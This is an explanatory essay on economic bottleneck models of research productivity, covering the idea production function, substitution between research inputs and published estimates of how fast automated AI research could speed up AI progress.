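# Bottleneck Models of Technological Progress and the Speed of AI Takeoff

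## Falling research productivity and the question of what limits progress next

In bottleneck models of technological progress, research needs researchers' thinking, computing power, data, time and human judgement together. The models show what happens when one of these inputs becomes plentiful and the others don't. Economists developed the equations to explain how economies grow. They and others now apply them to artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to do some of the research that produces better AI systems.

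In most of the technologies they have examined, economists have found that each improvement takes more research effort than the last, and the models start from this pattern. AI could supply that effort, but the question is then whether another input would limit progress instead. For example, a company with a hundred times as many researchers, all of them AI, would still have to test their ideas on the chips it owns.

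The converse question is whether chips and data limit progress less when research slows, perhaps because good ideas have become scarce, and there are fewer ideas to use them on. The answers to both questions depend on how easily one input can substitute for another and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second of these has been measured better.

### How much research an improvement takes

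Research productivity is the proportional rate of improvement in a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. Suppose a thousand researchers increase the density of transistors on a chip by 35 per cent a year. If the same growth rate later takes twenty thousand researchers, research productivity has fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level, even though chips are improving just as fast.

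Moore's Law is the doubling of chip density about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. Firms spend part of that money on equipment and computers, so the eighteenfold rise covers every input to chip research and can't show which of them was running short.

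Crops are a useful second case because an ear of corn is much the same product today as it was fifty years ago. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, research effort on corn and soybeans rose more than twentyfold counting only breeding and genetic work, or about sixfold including pesticides and fertilisers, but yields did not grow any faster.

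For the whole US economy, the measure of improvement is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Research effort is measured by dividing research spending by graduate wages. As more of the population goes to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional, and this method would then exaggerate the growth of research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, repeated their analysis with two other wage series. Economy-wide research productivity still fell by 4.1 or 4.4 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, which compounds to a more than thirtyfold fall.

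The pattern has exceptions. By one measure, research on cotton became more productive over forty years. Research productivity in new drugs, measured by approvals of new compounds, fell elevenfold from 1970 to 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was down fivefold from 1970. What's New Under the Sun also describes studies that repeat the analysis in other countries. They find that research productivity fell at German firms much as it did in the United States, fell more steeply at Chinese firms, and rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries while falling in others.

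### The idea production function

Economists summarise all this in an equation for the rate at which new improvements arrive, the idea production function:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology already reached, and dA/dt is how much is added to it per unit of time. In AI research, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the computing power used in a training run) needed to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Matching its pretraining performance took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, so A rose about 700-fold on that measure.

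R is research effort, and the exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger effort helps at any one moment. Doubling the effort doubles the number of improvements if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, for instance because people duplicate one another's work.

The exponent β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. To see this, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology is then R^λ · A^(−β), and a positive β pulls it down as A climbs. If effort stays constant, the value of β decides what kind of growth follows:

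- With β below 0, growth speeds up, because past discoveries make the next ones easier by more than enough.
- With β = 0, growth is exponential.
- With β between 0 and 1, technology gains more in absolute terms each year, but the percentage rate falls.
- With β = 1, the same absolute amount arrives every year.
- With β above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

Steady exponential growth with a positive β therefore needs effort that keeps growing, at β/λ times the growth rate of the technology. That is the treadmill that Bloom and colleagues documented. If λ is 1, research productivity equals A^(−β), and one can find β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. The appendix reports these values when the wage series grows 1 per cent a year faster than in the main study:

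| Technology | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn, first measure of research | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Corn, second measure | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 |
| Cotton, first measure | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 |
| Cotton, second measure | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |

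The last two columns rank the cases very differently. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet chips have by far the smaller β. Chip density doubled many times, and each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the last (2^0.2 is 1.15). The economy's productivity doubled only a couple of times, and each doubling cut research productivity by more than four fifths. β is the relevant figure for estimating what a burst of extra research would achieve, because a technology with a small β can improve a lot before the increasing difficulty of finding ideas cancels the gain.

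λ matters too. If it is below 1, part of the measured fall in research productivity comes from crowding: too many people working on the same problems in the same year. Crowding reduces the benefit of extra researchers at once, whereas a high β wears it away over time.

### Is the decline real?

Some of the measured fall in research productivity probably reflects researchers moving on to other goals, but this shift seems far too small to explain all of it. A crop that resists pests, for example, may be worth a great deal to a farmer without yielding more bushels. What's New Under the Sun calculates how large the shift would have to be to explain the whole fall. For research on corn yields to be as productive as ever, the share of corn research aimed at yields must have dropped by 83 to 95 per cent. For chips, the share aimed at density must have dropped from all of the research to about a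 twentieth.

Another objection is to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on an early draft of Bloom and colleagues' study noted that chips had already doubled in density 25 times, to some 32 million times the original level. On this view, it is unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many people as going from one to two. Someone who invents one new recipe a year adds 10 per cent to a stock of ten recipes but only 1 per cent to a stock of a hundred, even though her work has not got any harder.

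This objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it weakens the equation less, because steady recipe-writing is the case β = 1, and chips, at β = 0.2, did far better than that. What's New Under the Sun adds that the growth models under test predict exponential growth from a constant number of researchers because the researchers' computers, instruments and background knowledge improve along with the economy. The evidence suggests that these improvements have not been enough to sustain exponential growth without more researchers.

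More recent work challenges the economy-wide result. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and split the path from research to growth into two stages. They found no systematic decline in the first stage, from R&D to patents, where patents per unit of R&D rose. In the second, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and that link held fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for fell. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a compatible result for US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. The return on an extra dollar of R&D rose sharply, but they infer that innovations also became obsolete faster as firms competed. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes the popular version of the argument, that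 ideas may have become harder to sell.

A patent is a legal unit, so firms could be patenting smaller steps than they used to, although the steady link between patents and output per worker is some evidence against this. The cause of the decline across the whole economy is therefore uncertain, and the β of 2.5 may partly reflect competition between firms and other drags on growth that have little to do with discovery. The results for chips and corn are more reliable because they are based on counts of transistors and bushels. They are also a closer analogy for AI, where the question is how much research it takes to improve a technical measure.

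### When one input can replace another

So far R has been a single quantity. To ask what happens when only one part of research effort grows, one has to say how the parts combine, and the usual tool is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With two inputs it reads:

Y = [a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, such as the amount of useful research done. X could be research labour, the thinking done by people or AI systems, and Z could be experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. The weight a sets how much each input counts. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

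The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose compute becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to researchers. A company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of researchers to compute by about 5 per cent if σ = 0.5, and by about 20 per cent if σ = 2. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

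Give the two inputs equal weight, start both at 1 so that output is also 1, and double only one of them:

| σ | ρ | Relation between the inputs | Output after one input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Perfect complements, like left and right shoes | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1 | Complements | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 (as a limit) | The borderline case | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Substitutes | 1.46 |

Apart from the first row, the results are close together, which is one reason σ is hard to estimate from small changes. The results differ more when the changes are large. If σ is below 1 and one input keeps growing, output approaches a ceiling set by the other input. That other input has become a bottleneck, meaning it is so scarce relative to the growing input that adding more of the growing input barely helps. If σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an everyday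 example. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

Conversely, halving research labour in the same function, with σ = 0.5, cuts output by a third. One per cent more compute would then raise output by only 0.33 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent before. Compute therefore limits output less than it did, but the spare compute doesn't make up for the missing research labour, and researchers are now the scarce input. If the company keeps buying chips during the slowdown, research that later recovers will have more compute to work with and can grow further before compute limits it again.

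Doubling research labour has the opposite effect, and an extra 1 per cent of compute then raises output by 0.67 per cent. If σ is below 1, AI that supplied research labour in bulk would therefore ease the labour constraint but tighten the compute constraint. If σ is above 1, the plentiful input does a growing share of the work and the other matters less.

### Why full automation does not settle the matter

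Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI does a large part of AI research. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers or newly bought chips, don't grow. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress from better software alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more strictly, to mean capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

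In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that automation is enough. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Whether "unquestionably" is justified depends on the growth model. If each machine does research 10 per cent faster than its predecessor, but each improvement takes 20 per cent more work than the last, then every round takes about 9 per cent longer than the one before. Progress slows down even though the machines keep improving themselves with no human involved.

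Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition on two feedback loops. In the first, past algorithmic progress makes further progress easier or harder, and the exponent 1 − β measures the strength of this effect. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of the second loop is the percentage gain in capabilities from 1 per cent better algorithms, multiplied by the percentage gain in the rate of algorithmic improvement from 1 per cent more capability. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, or equivalently, if the strength of the second loop is greater than β.

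If both steps of that loop pass on a good part of each gain, and the product is 0.5, a technology with the β of computer chips would take off and one with the β of the US economy would fizzle. Neither figure is an estimate for AI. The condition has no term for who does the research. Full automation may well strengthen the second loop, but it would still have to strengthen it enough to meet the condition. In principle, partial automation could meet it first.

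Bottlenecks can weaken the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. If research labour and compute are complements and labour is already abundant, more capable AI researchers add less to the rate of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues stress that an acceleration may therefore be temporary. A software intelligence explosion is the hardest case to sustain because hardware is fixed, so only better software can relieve the compute shortage.

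Knowing when research is automated would tell us roughly when a takeoff would begin, but not how fast it would be. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish when AI could match human researchers at equal cost from when it replaces them, because slow adoption or regulation may keep people doing research for some time.

### The hundredfold case

We can compare the models using one numerical example, in which research labour increases 100-fold and every other input stays the same: experimental compute, training compute, data and hours of human judgement. The example leaves aside how a company would pay for so many AI researchers or find the computing power to run them.

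In any model of AI research, how much progress speeds up depends on λ (crowding) and σ (how far thinking can replace the inputs that have not grown). How long the speed-up lasts depends mostly on β and on whether better AI feeds back into more research. A model may therefore allow a huge speed-up that ends within a few doublings as ideas get harder to find, or a modest one that lasts for decades.

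## AI researchers working against falling returns

If research needs only thinking, R in the idea production function is research labour alone, and progress can slow only because ideas get harder to find. No real AI company works like this, but the simple case shows the effect of falling research productivity alone, and many estimates of how fast AI could improve itself start from it.

### A single jump in research labour

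If research labour is fixed, the growth rate of technology, g, equals a constant times A^(−β). When A rises by 1 per cent, g falls by about β per cent. Since A is rising at the rate g, the growth rate itself must be falling at the rate β·g:

dg/dt = −β·g²

This means that 1/g rises by β every year. If growth starts at g0, then after t years it is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β·g0·t)

Growth never stops, but its rate halves after 1/(β·g0) years, and the next halving takes twice as long. A higher g0 makes growth start faster but fade sooner, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. By the time the growth rate has halved, the technology has improved by a factor of 2^(1/β), whatever g0 is. That is a 32-fold improvement with the β of chip density (0.2), but an improvement of only about a third with the β of the US economy (2.5).

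In the hundredfold case, growth at first speeds up by a factor of 100^λ, which is 100 if λ = 1. If λ = 0.5, the factor is 10, because the extra researchers get in one another's way. The table shows a technology that doubled once a year before the jump, with research labour constant afterwards. Speeds are multiples of the growth rate before the jump.

| β | λ | Speed at once | Speed after a year | Doublings in the first year | Time until growth is back to its old rate |
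|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 6.7 | 19.5 | 7.1 years |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 6.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 years |
| 2.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 7 months |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 months |

λ makes a large difference to how much progress the jump brings and very little to how long the boost lasts. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, ten years' worth of progress arrives in the first year, but after that growth is less than three times its old rate and still falling.

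### When better AI does the research

AI research labour would not stay fixed, even on a fixed number of chips. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The simplest assumption is that research labour is proportional to A. The growth rate is then a constant times A^(λ−β), and the same steps as before give

g(t) = g0 / (1 − (λ − β)·g0·t)

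What happens next depends on r, the returns to research, which in this model equals λ/β:

- If r is below 1, growth still fades, though more slowly than with fixed labour, because β − λ has taken the place of β.
- If r is exactly 1, growth stays at g0 and the technology improves exponentially.
- If r is above 1, growth keeps rising, and the formula gives infinite growth after 1/((λ − β)·g0) years.

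Each doubling of A doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

But r alone doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises by 41 per cent each time the technology doubles. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, it rises by only 7 per cent, although r is 2 in both cases.

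In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the threshold with an imaginary laboratory that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers.

If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If every doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and an infinite series of them would take eight months in total. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so falling research productivity doesn't rule out an acceleration.

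In the hundredfold case, AI labour can also keep growing after the jump. If λ = 0.5 and a technology used to double once a year, the jump raises it to ten doublings a year. If r is 1, the technology keeps doubling at that rate. If r is 0.5, growth falls within a year to just over twice its old rate. If r is 2, growth becomes infinite after seven months. That is impossible in reality, so in this last case the model must break down at some point, and r must fall.

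The threshold of 1 also depends on the assumption that twice the algorithmic efficiency means twice the research labour. Under the more general condition of Cunningham and colleagues, a weaker link between the two raises the threshold. If 1 per cent better algorithms add only half a per cent to research effort, r has to be above 2 before progress accelerates by itself. (Their 2026 calibration put AI progress below the threshold.)

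### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson argue that fully automating AI research would bring a jump and a feedback loop. The jump would come from running many copies of a model at once, which is possible because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy. They estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. If each copy worked as well as a top researcher, the efficiency of AI software might double every month or two instead of every six months.

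They also give a reason why the jump could be small at first. The first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better algorithms reduced the computing power they needed.

After the jump, the pace of progress depends on r. Eth and Davidson assume that the first doubling takes a month, and they leave crowding out of the calculation. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this very roughly comparable to a year of recent progress in the leading systems from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, and the fifth takes less than five days.

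So a fizzle would not feel slow to people living through it. Without any new chips, it could produce about a year of progress at roughly today's pace, starting from AI that can already do all of AI research.

### How r has been estimated

If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this way of calculating r the naive method. They tested it against a more careful one, which adds random noise to the idea production function and finds the values of λ and β that best fit the data.

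Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record their tests. Between 2013 and 2024 its software became 55 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of tests per day grew by 23 per cent a year, so the naive estimate of r is 2.4. The careful method gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the careful estimate is right, the naive one is almost three times too high and on the wrong side of the threshold of 1. But the careful estimate is too imprecise to rule out an r above that threshold.

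Using Stockfish to predict what AI labour would do has another problem. Each test is an experiment run on computers, so the estimate measures the return to more experiments, which combine people's ideas with computing power.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the authors who had published on the subject:

| Field | Period | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
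|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, training compute | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the solvers' range is entirely above 1. Each estimate rests on a single figure for how much the software improved over the whole period and on loose starting assumptions about λ and β. Erdil and colleagues warn that with so little data they can't check whether the model fits these fields at all.

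More data doesn't always help. There were 66 yearly observations for the US economy, but researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that these were worth only about three independent observations. That was not enough to reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If both series grow exponentially, one can estimate the ratio λ/β from the data, but not λ or β separately. One might then know that progress would accelerate, but not whether the acceleration would take months or decades.

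It is also unclear whose work to count. For a chess program, one could count only the people developing the top programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower r. Some of the causation may also run from progress to researchers, since people may join a field because it is already advancing quickly.

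For large language models, researchers can only estimate r by dividing growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that pretraining algorithms became three times as efficient each year, while total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by that of the second gives an r between 1.0 and 1.6. Using a recent estimate that all AI algorithms together, including those applied after pretraining, improve tenfold a year gives an r between 2.1 and 3.3. These are naive estimates, like the one that went wrong for Stockfish. The staff figures include people who do no research, and the periods don't match exactly.

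The most serious weakness is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers. Computer vision researchers in 2022 could run far larger experiments than those in 2012, so an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution. If the number of researchers and computing power grew equally fast and each accounted for half the progress, the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision would fall to 0.7 once computing power stopped growing, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

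Eth and Davidson recognise this. They first raise the estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4, because figures for training efficiency leave out improvements made after training and the value of new capabilities. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Because that range includes both outcomes, they conclude only that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely".

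### Simulating the explosion

With r this uncertain, one can try many values and count the outcomes. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) does this with a simulation that starts when AI can do all of AI research and the supply of chips stops growing. Each run draws values at random for the main unknowns:

- The initial speed-up of software progress is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
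- r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The ceiling on software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point.

A fourth number, between 0.15 and 0.6, determines how much an instant doubling of AI workers speeds up research. Each time the software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, where no amount of research brings any more progress.

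Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Five AI researchers asked about this scenario expected total AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times faster. Their average answer of 5 implies that software progress would be about 10 times faster, if software has driven half of total progress. A simple growth model gave a software speed-up of 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

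Forethought reached its median for r by adjusting the computer vision estimate of 1.4. It doubled the estimate because better training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. It then reduced the figure to 1.7 because the supply of chips would be fixed, and to 1.2 because ideas would have become harder to find by 2030. The final figure is close to the original estimate, but the adjustments are largely based on judgement. Without the doubling for capabilities, the median would be 0.6, and progress in a typical run would slow from the start.

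The ceiling is even more of a guess. Forethought supposes that the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways learning could be more efficient than in people, such as better data. No measured gain in AI training efficiency is close to that total.

Forethought reports the results in years of total AI progress at the recent pace, from software and hardware together:

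| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The authors say that only the first digit should be taken seriously. They also conclude that progress could not be 30 times faster over a whole year without a radically new approach to AI. Effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 30 years of progress at that rate would take 30 orders of magnitude, but the ceiling is at most 16 in any run.

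The result for three years depends heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. Software accounts for only half of recent progress, so it alone would have to advance at six times its previous speed to deliver three years of total progress in one. About 60 per cent of the runs start at or above that speed, and almost the same share reach the target. Some runs must have started slower and sped up enough to reach it within the year, while a roughly equal number started fast enough but slowed and missed it.

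The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. Ten years of progress in four months would require software to advance 60 times faster than before. Even the fastest runs start at little more than half that speed, but 12 per cent of all runs still make that much progress in four months.

In a run with median values, the feedback is weak. Each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and r drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. The typical software intelligence explosion in this simulation is therefore a large jump, followed by a mild acceleration and a long slowdown.

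### What the simulation does with fixed compute

Forethought includes computing power for experiments as an input alongside research labour. It combines the two with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 and, at the median, gives them equal weight. With equal weights, 1 per cent more research labour always adds half a per cent to total research input, however scarce compute becomes relative to labour.

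At the median values, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress 4 times faster if it comes from adding AI workers, and 10 times faster if it comes from the same workers thinking a hundred times as fast. The second figure is higher because faster workers don't duplicate one another's efforts.

Fixed compute therefore makes extra labour less valuable, and Forethought also lowers r to reflect this. But with an elasticity of 1, labour can achieve any amount on the same chips, so compute can slow research without ever becoming a bottleneck. Forethought calls this an important assumption, and it means the simulation can't be used to test whether such a bottleneck would occur.

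A version that allows for the time needed to train each new model gave nearly the same results as the original.

### Running out of low-hanging fruit

The models so far assume that AI researchers can find every kind of improvement that people can. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from the common observation that AI agents contribute to advanced research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. To help measure that contribution, they model an agent that helps optimise an algorithm as a robot that helps pick apples.

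Suppose an orchard has 1,000 apples, people pick 100 a month, and a robot can reach only the lowest 300. The robot might pick those 300 in a week. Anyone measuring the harvest that week would report an enormous speed-up, but people would then go back to picking 100 apples a month, all from ladders. The robot would have saved them at most three months of work. A hundred robots of the same height would clear the low branches sooner, but only a taller robot could reach more apples.

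Here, extra labour brings a burst of progress and then none until the AI learns to do something new. This differs from the falling returns in the idea production function, where extra labour always brings some extra progress, though less and less.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" in AI training. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls only by about half. Progress may accelerate while the process AI can improve still uses much of the computing power, then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes more.

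If AI can solve only the easier research problems, the historical estimates of r will be too high for it, because they come from human researchers who could work on problems of any difficulty. The easier problems would also already be solved by the time more capable AI arrived. Forethought partly allows for this in a version of its simulation where AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation.

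In that version, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. But Forethought had also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away, since the simulation now started earlier, and it attributes the increase to these changes. The AI in this version still speeds up all software research equally.

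## How a bottleneck moves when inputs are complements

Forethought's simulation rules out bottlenecks by setting the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. If σ is below 1, the important questions are how soon output gets near its ceiling and which input is worth increasing next.

### One input becomes abundant

Suppose research needs research labour (a), equipment for experiments (b) and human judgement (c), all equally important. With σ = 0.5, the CES function is the harmonic mean of the three:

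Output = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The three fractions are like the times taken by three consecutive steps. Speeding up the first step a hundredfold removes almost all of its time, but the other two take as long as before. In the table, b and c start at 1 and only a differs between the rows.

| a | Output | Cost share of a | Extra output if b then doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 14% |
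| 1 | 1.00 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 5% | 31% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.5% | 33% |

When research labour increases a hundredfold, output rises by only 49 per cent, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. No amount of research labour can raise output above 1.5 times its starting level.

Although there is a hundred times as much of a, its cost share falls to 0.5 per cent because the value of one more unit drops by a factor of about 4,500. One more unit of b or c is worth more than twice as much as before. Doubling b now adds 33 per cent to output, compared with 0.25 per cent from doubling a.

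Charles Jones makes the same point about jobs: weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable.

If b also rises a hundredfold, c becomes the only bottleneck:

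| a, b, c | Output | Cost shares of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 100, 1, 1 | 1.49 | 0.5%, 50%, 50% |
| 100, 100, 1 | 2.94 | 1%, 1%, 98% |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Each row adds a hundredfold increase in one input. The first increase multiplies output by about 1.5, the second by 2 and the third by 34. The first two gains would have given little reason to expect one as large as the third.

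If this output is the R of the idea production function and λ = 1, growth in the hundredfold case immediately becomes 1.49 times as fast, compared with 100 times as fast when research needed only labour. The boost also ends sooner: for a technology that used to double once a year, growth returns to its old rate after 2.4 years instead of 7.1 if β is 0.2, and after 11 months instead of 2.9 years if β is 0.5.

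The feedback from better AI to more research weakens too. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to A while b and c stay fixed. Adding 1 per cent more labour then raises research output by 1 per cent times labour's cost share, so growth speeds up only while that share is above β. For chip density, β is 0.2. Labour's share starts at 33 per cent, so growth accelerates at first, but by the time research labour has doubled, the share has fallen to 20 per cent and growth stops accelerating.

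### One input becomes less productive

Now suppose a unit of research labour achieves half as much as before, so a falls to 0.5. Output drops by 25 per cent and labour's cost share rises to 50 per cent. Doubling b would now add 14 per cent to output instead of 20. As with two inputs, the slowdown makes the other inputs less of a constraint only in the sense that increasing them would help less.

Restoring output to 1 would require doubling both b and c. If a fell to a third or lower, no increase in b and c would be enough. Shifting the laboratory's budget towards research labour also helps little, raising output from 0.75 to 0.77 if all three inputs cost the same.

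A slowdown can also affect every input equally. For example, the term A^(−β) in the idea production function reduces the productivity of labour, equipment and judgement by the same proportion. The cost shares then don't change, and each input limits research as much as it did before.

### Cost disease, O-rings and weak links

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described the shift in cost shares across whole industries. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces far more. Rising productivity in factories pushes up wages there, so orchestras must also pay more to keep their musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want both, a growing share of spending goes to the industries that improve slowly, and these increasingly set the growth rate of the whole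 economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product works only if every task succeeds. If each of ten tasks succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the product works 35 per cent of the time. Perfecting nine of them raises this to 90 per cent, and any further gain has to come from the tenth.

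In 2011 Charles Jones used the idea of weak links, in a production function with σ below 1, to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to automation. In its simplest example, every task but one has infinite output, yet total output is no more than the output of the remaining task.

### What infinite productivity is worth

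Jones and Tonetti use this logic to calculate the most that an economy could gain if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks. Let s be the share of total cost that goes to those tasks at the start. In a CES function, each group of tasks contributes a term to Y^ρ, and under competition the group's cost share equals its share of that sum. The calculation then takes three steps:

- Before automation, the tasks that stay as they are contribute (1 − s) · Y^ρ.
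- With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for the automated tasks shrinks to zero as their output goes to infinity.
- The new output therefore satisfies Ynew^ρ = (1 − s) · Y^ρ.

Taking the root gives

Ynew / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, this gives the ceiling of 1.5 from the three-input example. Jones and Tonetti work out two cases. In one, AI does everything software does today, and software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. In the other, AI does all cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks.

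| σ | Gain from software (s = 2%) | Gain from cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

They choose σ = 0.3 and report that infinite productivity in cognitive work, which is a third of the economy's work, would raise output by 18 per cent (the formula gives 19). That gain is remarkably small, but it depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple.

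The formula holds the remaining tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever work people would do after leaving cognitive jobs. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the existing workers and machines, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78 per cent. Lawyers and programmers would probably be less productive than existing electricians and nurses, at least at first, so the true gain would probably lie between the formula's figure and 78 per cent.

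Both figures are for a one-off rise in output. They don't account for automating research, which could raise output year after year.

### Research on a fixed budget

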